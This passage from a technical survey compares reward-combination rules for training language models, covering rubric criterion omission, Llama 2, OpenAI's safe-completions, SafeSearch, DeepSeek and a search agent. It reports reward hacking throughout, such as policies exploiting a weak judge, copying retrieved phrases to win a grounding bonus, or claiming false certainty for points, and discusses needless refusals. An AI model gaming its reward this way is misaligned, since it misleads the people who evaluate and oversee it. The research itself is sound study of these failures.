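They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only for evaluation. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model on two benchmarks outside the training data. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria omitted | HealthBench-Hard, peak | Late | ResearchQA, peak | Late |
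|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Most of the benefit came late in training, when the policy trained on the full rubric had begun to exploit the training judge. Omission slowed the decline without stopping it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria omitted and 21.5 points with none omitted. Omitting 60% was too much, leaving the late medical score half a point below the full rubric's. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did worse than the plain sum, scoring 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard.

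Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each is independently omitted half the time, all three are omitted together only one time in eight. Omitting similar criteria as a block raises that chance to one in two, and did better than independent omission at every model size.

In Li and colleagues' experiments with two or three rewards, dropping easy rewards at random had given little protection. A rubric has many more criteria, so a policy that neglects the substance of an answer probably loses more reward on the steps when an easy criterion is dropped.

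### Judging errors and missing criteria

None of these rules can be better than the verdicts it combines. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate errors in the verdicts from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

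With the weak judge on medical prompts, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The stronger judge therefore reduced this exploitation but did not end it.

The most common error, in 33% of cases, was crediting a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one. This error is a particular risk for conjunctive grouping, because the judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave one verdict per group. Developers could ask for a separate verdict on each criterion and combine them with a program, but then false rejections accumulate. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that a response meets, a response that meets all eight criteria in a group fails the group about a third of the time.

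Training with the stronger judge did not fix a more basic problem, which was that the rubric often rewarded answers the panel considered worse when judging without it. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

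Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics leave out important faults. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, and only 8.6% was on criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or check that the response avoids a fault. But their evidence is a correlation, and the policy was trained on a weighted sum, so compensation may explain part of the reversal. In the similar medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changing only the combination rule recovered about a third of the loss.

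The fever example separates the three failures:

- **Judging error:** the judge credits a referral that the response never makes. A more accurate judge would fix this.
- **Bad combination:** the judge correctly marks the referral as missing, but the response wins on easy criteria. A gate on the referral would fix this.
- **Missing criterion:** the response makes the referral after 2,000 characters of other advice, and nothing in the rubric says that it must come first. Changing the rule or the judge's accuracy on the existing criteria would not fix this.

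A rubric can also reward the wrong thing. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the evidence could not settle the question, but an answer that claimed a probability of exactly 0.0% earned 64 points more than an honest one. Failure clauses and new vetoes can help with such defects because they change what the judge checks. Random omission does not change the criteria themselves, so *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing them before training.

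## What developers report about the rules they use

Training reports show which combination rules developers use in real training runs, and sometimes how those rules fail. They are weaker evidence of which rule works best, because developers usually change the rule together with the data, the evaluators and the algorithm. Developers also choose what to publish, so exploitation may have occurred even if a report doesn't mention it.

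### Switching between safety and helpfulness

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early rule for two learned heads. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model struggled to learn both. With the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$ running from 0 to 1, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15, \\ R_h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

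On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score below 0.15 receives a reward below 0.15, however helpful it is. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't count, so the reward doesn't discourage needless refusals.

The rule works like a gate, but it swaps one score for the other instead of adding them, so raising a response's safety score past the threshold can lower its reward. On an untagged prompt, a useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14. If its safety score rises to 0.16, its reward falls to 0.05.

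On the test set Meta used to choose the threshold, 89% of the responses below it were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. The other 45% would have earned their full helpfulness score on an untagged prompt, so much of the protection probably came from the tags. Before training, Meta also converted the combined scores back to an unbounded scale and standardised them, which made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the KL penalty.

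Meta checked for overoptimization by scoring the policies with a more general reward model trained on public data, and saw no divergence from human preferences. The researchers suggested that retraining on fresh comparisons may have helped. They didn't publish a comparison with summing the reward models' scores, so the results can't show what the switch contributed.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

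OpenAI trained earlier models such as o3 to either comply with or refuse a request, depending on what the user seemed to intend. That works badly for *dual-use* requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In one example, o3 gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge, then refused when the same question sounded slightly more suspicious.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement that OpenAI used for GPT-5. For response $i$, the reward is

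$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i,$$

where $h_i$ is helpfulness and $s_i$ is safety, both from 0 to 1. A severe or clear violation of the content policy gets a safety score of 0 and therefore earns nothing. A minor or borderline violation gets an intermediate score. The helpfulness model gives credit for doing what the user asked, but also for explaining a refusal well or offering a safe alternative.

The product favors compromises that a sum can miss. In the earlier example of a risky question, no weighted sum selects the careful partial answer. Under the product, that answer scores 0.20, while the full answer and the refusal score 0.

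When safety scores are intermediate, the formula still lets helpfulness partly make up for lower safety. A borderline answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.54, more than a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.5. The formula also gives a completely useless refusal zero reward, the same as a dangerous answer. Without the credit for well-explained refusals, the policy would have no incentive to refuse when it can't find a safe way to help.

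OpenAI tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In a controlled experiment, it compared two models resembling o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The approach made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 and a concrete, appropriate alternative scores 3, so much of the gain probably reflects fewer bare refusals.

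GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. On a set of prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. These results make it less likely that the new model had merely learned to score well with OpenAI's automatic graders.

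None of these tests isolates the effect of multiplying the two scores. The controlled experiment replaced the whole safety-training procedure, including an earlier fine-tuning stage that taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues didn't compare the product with a sum, a gate or a minimum of the same scores.

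### Paying for helpfulness only when an answer is safe

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025), a related experiment by Amazon and the University of Illinois, does isolate part of the reward. The project trained agents that search for information before answering. On harmful prompts, an unsafe answer earned −1.5 and a safe one earned its helpfulness score, from 1 to 4. Unlike the product rule, this rule always ranks a useless refusal above a dangerous answer.

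They compared this reward with one that pays 4 for any safe answer. They also tested a small extra reward for each safe search query, with a larger penalty for each unsafe one. The table shows the results of PPO training for a 7-billion-parameter model on 919 harmful prompts.

| Training reward | Unsafe answers | Helpfulness of safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness on ordinary questions only | 32.4% | 2.55 |
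| Fixed reward for safety | 3.0% | 1.84 |
| Helpfulness if safe | 8.9% | 2.42 |
| Fixed reward, with query reward | 2.6% | 1.81 |
| Helpfulness if safe, with query reward | 2.2% | 2.69 |

With a fixed reward, the policy gained nothing by doing more than refusing. Rewarding helpfulness made safe answers more useful but nearly tripled the share of unsafe ones, even though unsafe answers never earned a reward. The policy also searched on 42% of these prompts, up from 15%, and harmful answers tended to be more common when it searched, especially with unsafe queries. Adding the query reward removed the increase in harmful answers.

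The rule therefore ranked answers as intended, but it also encouraged a risky habit in the process of reaching them. The evidence is weaker because the same language model judged the answers in both training and evaluation. On a set of adversarial prompts, safe answers from the full method were also less helpful than those from correctness training alone (2.16 against 2.88).

### Correctness and format

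Developers of reasoning models usually start with a programmed check for correctness. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists accuracy and format rewards for Skywork-OR1, accuracy and length for Light-R1, and accuracy alone for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero.

DeepSeek's own rule was an equally weighted sum. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give it as

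$$R_{\text{rule}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}},$$

where the format reward requires the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a small model from the phone maker vivo, instead multiplies the answer reward by 0.1 if the format is wrong and by another 0.1 if the text is repetitive. The next table compares the two rules, assuming that each check gives 0 or 1 and that the text isn't repetitive.

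| Response | DeepSeek's sum | BlueLM's product |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 2 | 1 |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, right format | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong format | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, which gives a well-formatted wrong answer the same reward as a badly formatted correct one. Similar sums severely reduced accuracy in several of the experiments with brevity rewards, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME competition.

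The likely reason is that the two rewards barely compete. A long, careful solution can use the tags as easily as a guess can, so guessing gets no extra format reward. A length limit can conflict with correctness, because working through a hard problem takes space. BlueLM's developers give their length reward only when the answer is correct, which is the gate that worked best in Li and colleagues' experiments.

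DeepSeek-R1-Zero also tended to mix languages in its reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a third reward, equal to the share of words in the target language. Under this sum, a correct answer with half its reasoning in the wrong language scores 2.5, more than the 2 for a wrong answer with no other fault. In a separate test, the language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the output easier to read.

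### Limiting when a reward applies

In the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, Guo and colleagues combined all the rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}.$$

Much of the formula routes prompts to different rewards, although it looks like a sum of every quality. Reasoning prompts use the programmed checks, and general prompts use a learned reward model. Each general prompt belongs to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset and gets only that dataset's reward. Helpfulness therefore can't offset a lack of safety in the reward for a prompt, but the safety model doesn't score answers to helpfulness prompts.

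The developers also used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because they found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, they didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. This resembles early stopping applied to the least reliable reward models, while the programmed checks stay in use throughout.

Scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests graded by a language model, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in this last stage. But the developers had labeled the helpfulness model's training data using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the policy may partly have learned what this kind of judge scores highly. On AIME, accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

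Moonshot AI took the opposite approach with Kimi K2.5, in which one model splits a task among several sub-agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), its reward is

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}},$$

where the three terms reward the outcome of the task, a real gain in speed from working in parallel, and sub-agents that finish their work. Training gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero. The auxiliary rewards help the model discover parallel work early on, and by the end it can't gain anything by starting needless sub-agents.

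Reducing the weights on the auxiliary rewards works only if the policy still attempts the main task when those rewards disappear, which the policy in Li and colleagues' Lagrangian run did not do. Moonshot has published too little about the data, the optimiser and the effect of each term for others to reproduce its result.

### Trading accuracy for length, or separating the goals

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that limiting output length with an auxiliary reward model holds back the released model's performance, which improves when the limit is removed. The developers kept the limit anyway, and the released model scored about as well as a competitor, Kimi K2 Thinking, with far fewer tokens.

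*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes of reasoning effort, each trained with its own length penalty and context limit. Users can therefore choose how long an output to accept, whereas the previous model used one compromise for everyone.

DeepSeek also replaced the stage that had mixed many rewards. It now trains separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains one final model to imitate more than ten of them on its own responses. If $\pi_i$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the final policy $\pi$ minimises

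$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i).$$

This doesn't by itself avoid the problems of a weighted sum. If every specialist applied to every prompt, the best policy would be a weighted geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities. If each specialist had also maximised its own reward from the same starting model with the same KL penalty, that policy would be exactly the one that maximises a weighted average of their rewards. The method separates the goals only to the extent that each prompt draws on the relevant specialist, as DeepSeek says it does. It separates mathematics from coding, but correctness and length are still combined in the reward that trains each specialist.

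DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for tasks that a program can't check. Instead, the policy grades responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to grade and write together. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but a policy that grades responses like its own may miss the mistakes it tends to make.

### A search agent's reward and its repair

*What Broke & Why* (2026), Luv Verma's account of a search agent, describes failures in more detail than most company reports do. The agent's reward was a sum of five parts. One of them, a grounding bonus, checked only whether words in the answer appeared in the retrieved passages.

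By step 1,000, the agent looked well behaved, with about one search per question and a grounding score of about 88%, but its accuracy on held-out questions had already fallen. A word-matching check doesn't test whether a phrase answers the question, so an agent could score well by copying the wrong phrase from a passage.

Verma repaired the reward with the gradual gate described earlier. The gate removes penalties as well as bonuses, so an agent that gives a completely wrong answer isn't penalized for pointless searches. It also handles negative totals better than a sharp gate. If the four behavioral terms total −0.3, a fully correct answer still earns 0.78, and a more correct answer earns more unless the penalties exceed the bonus by more than about 1.08.

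In follow-up runs, Verma removed one part of the later system at a time. Without the gate, the agent did worse but didn't collapse. Without Clip-Cov, a technique for controlling how the policy explores, it also didn't collapse, but its progress was less steady. He concludes that the gate improves learning but isn't needed to prevent collapse, so the summed reward probably wasn't the only cause of the original collapse. His tests of the separate reward terms are less complete. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, he paused the run without the search penalty at about step 250, and the run without the repetition penalty had not produced a result.

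Some of the largest gains came from changes unrelated to the reward. Raising the agent's turn limit to four increased accuracy on multi-step questions by about 15 percentage points. In another run, Verma rewrote the description of the search tool, and accuracy reached 61.1% on TriviaQA and 33.3% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. His final scorecard lists the same figures for the agent with the gated reward, so it is unclear which change they reflect.

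Small evaluations added to the uncertainty. The best version of the agent scored 66.7% on TriviaQA when tested with about 36 questions per dataset, but 55.6% with 500 questions.
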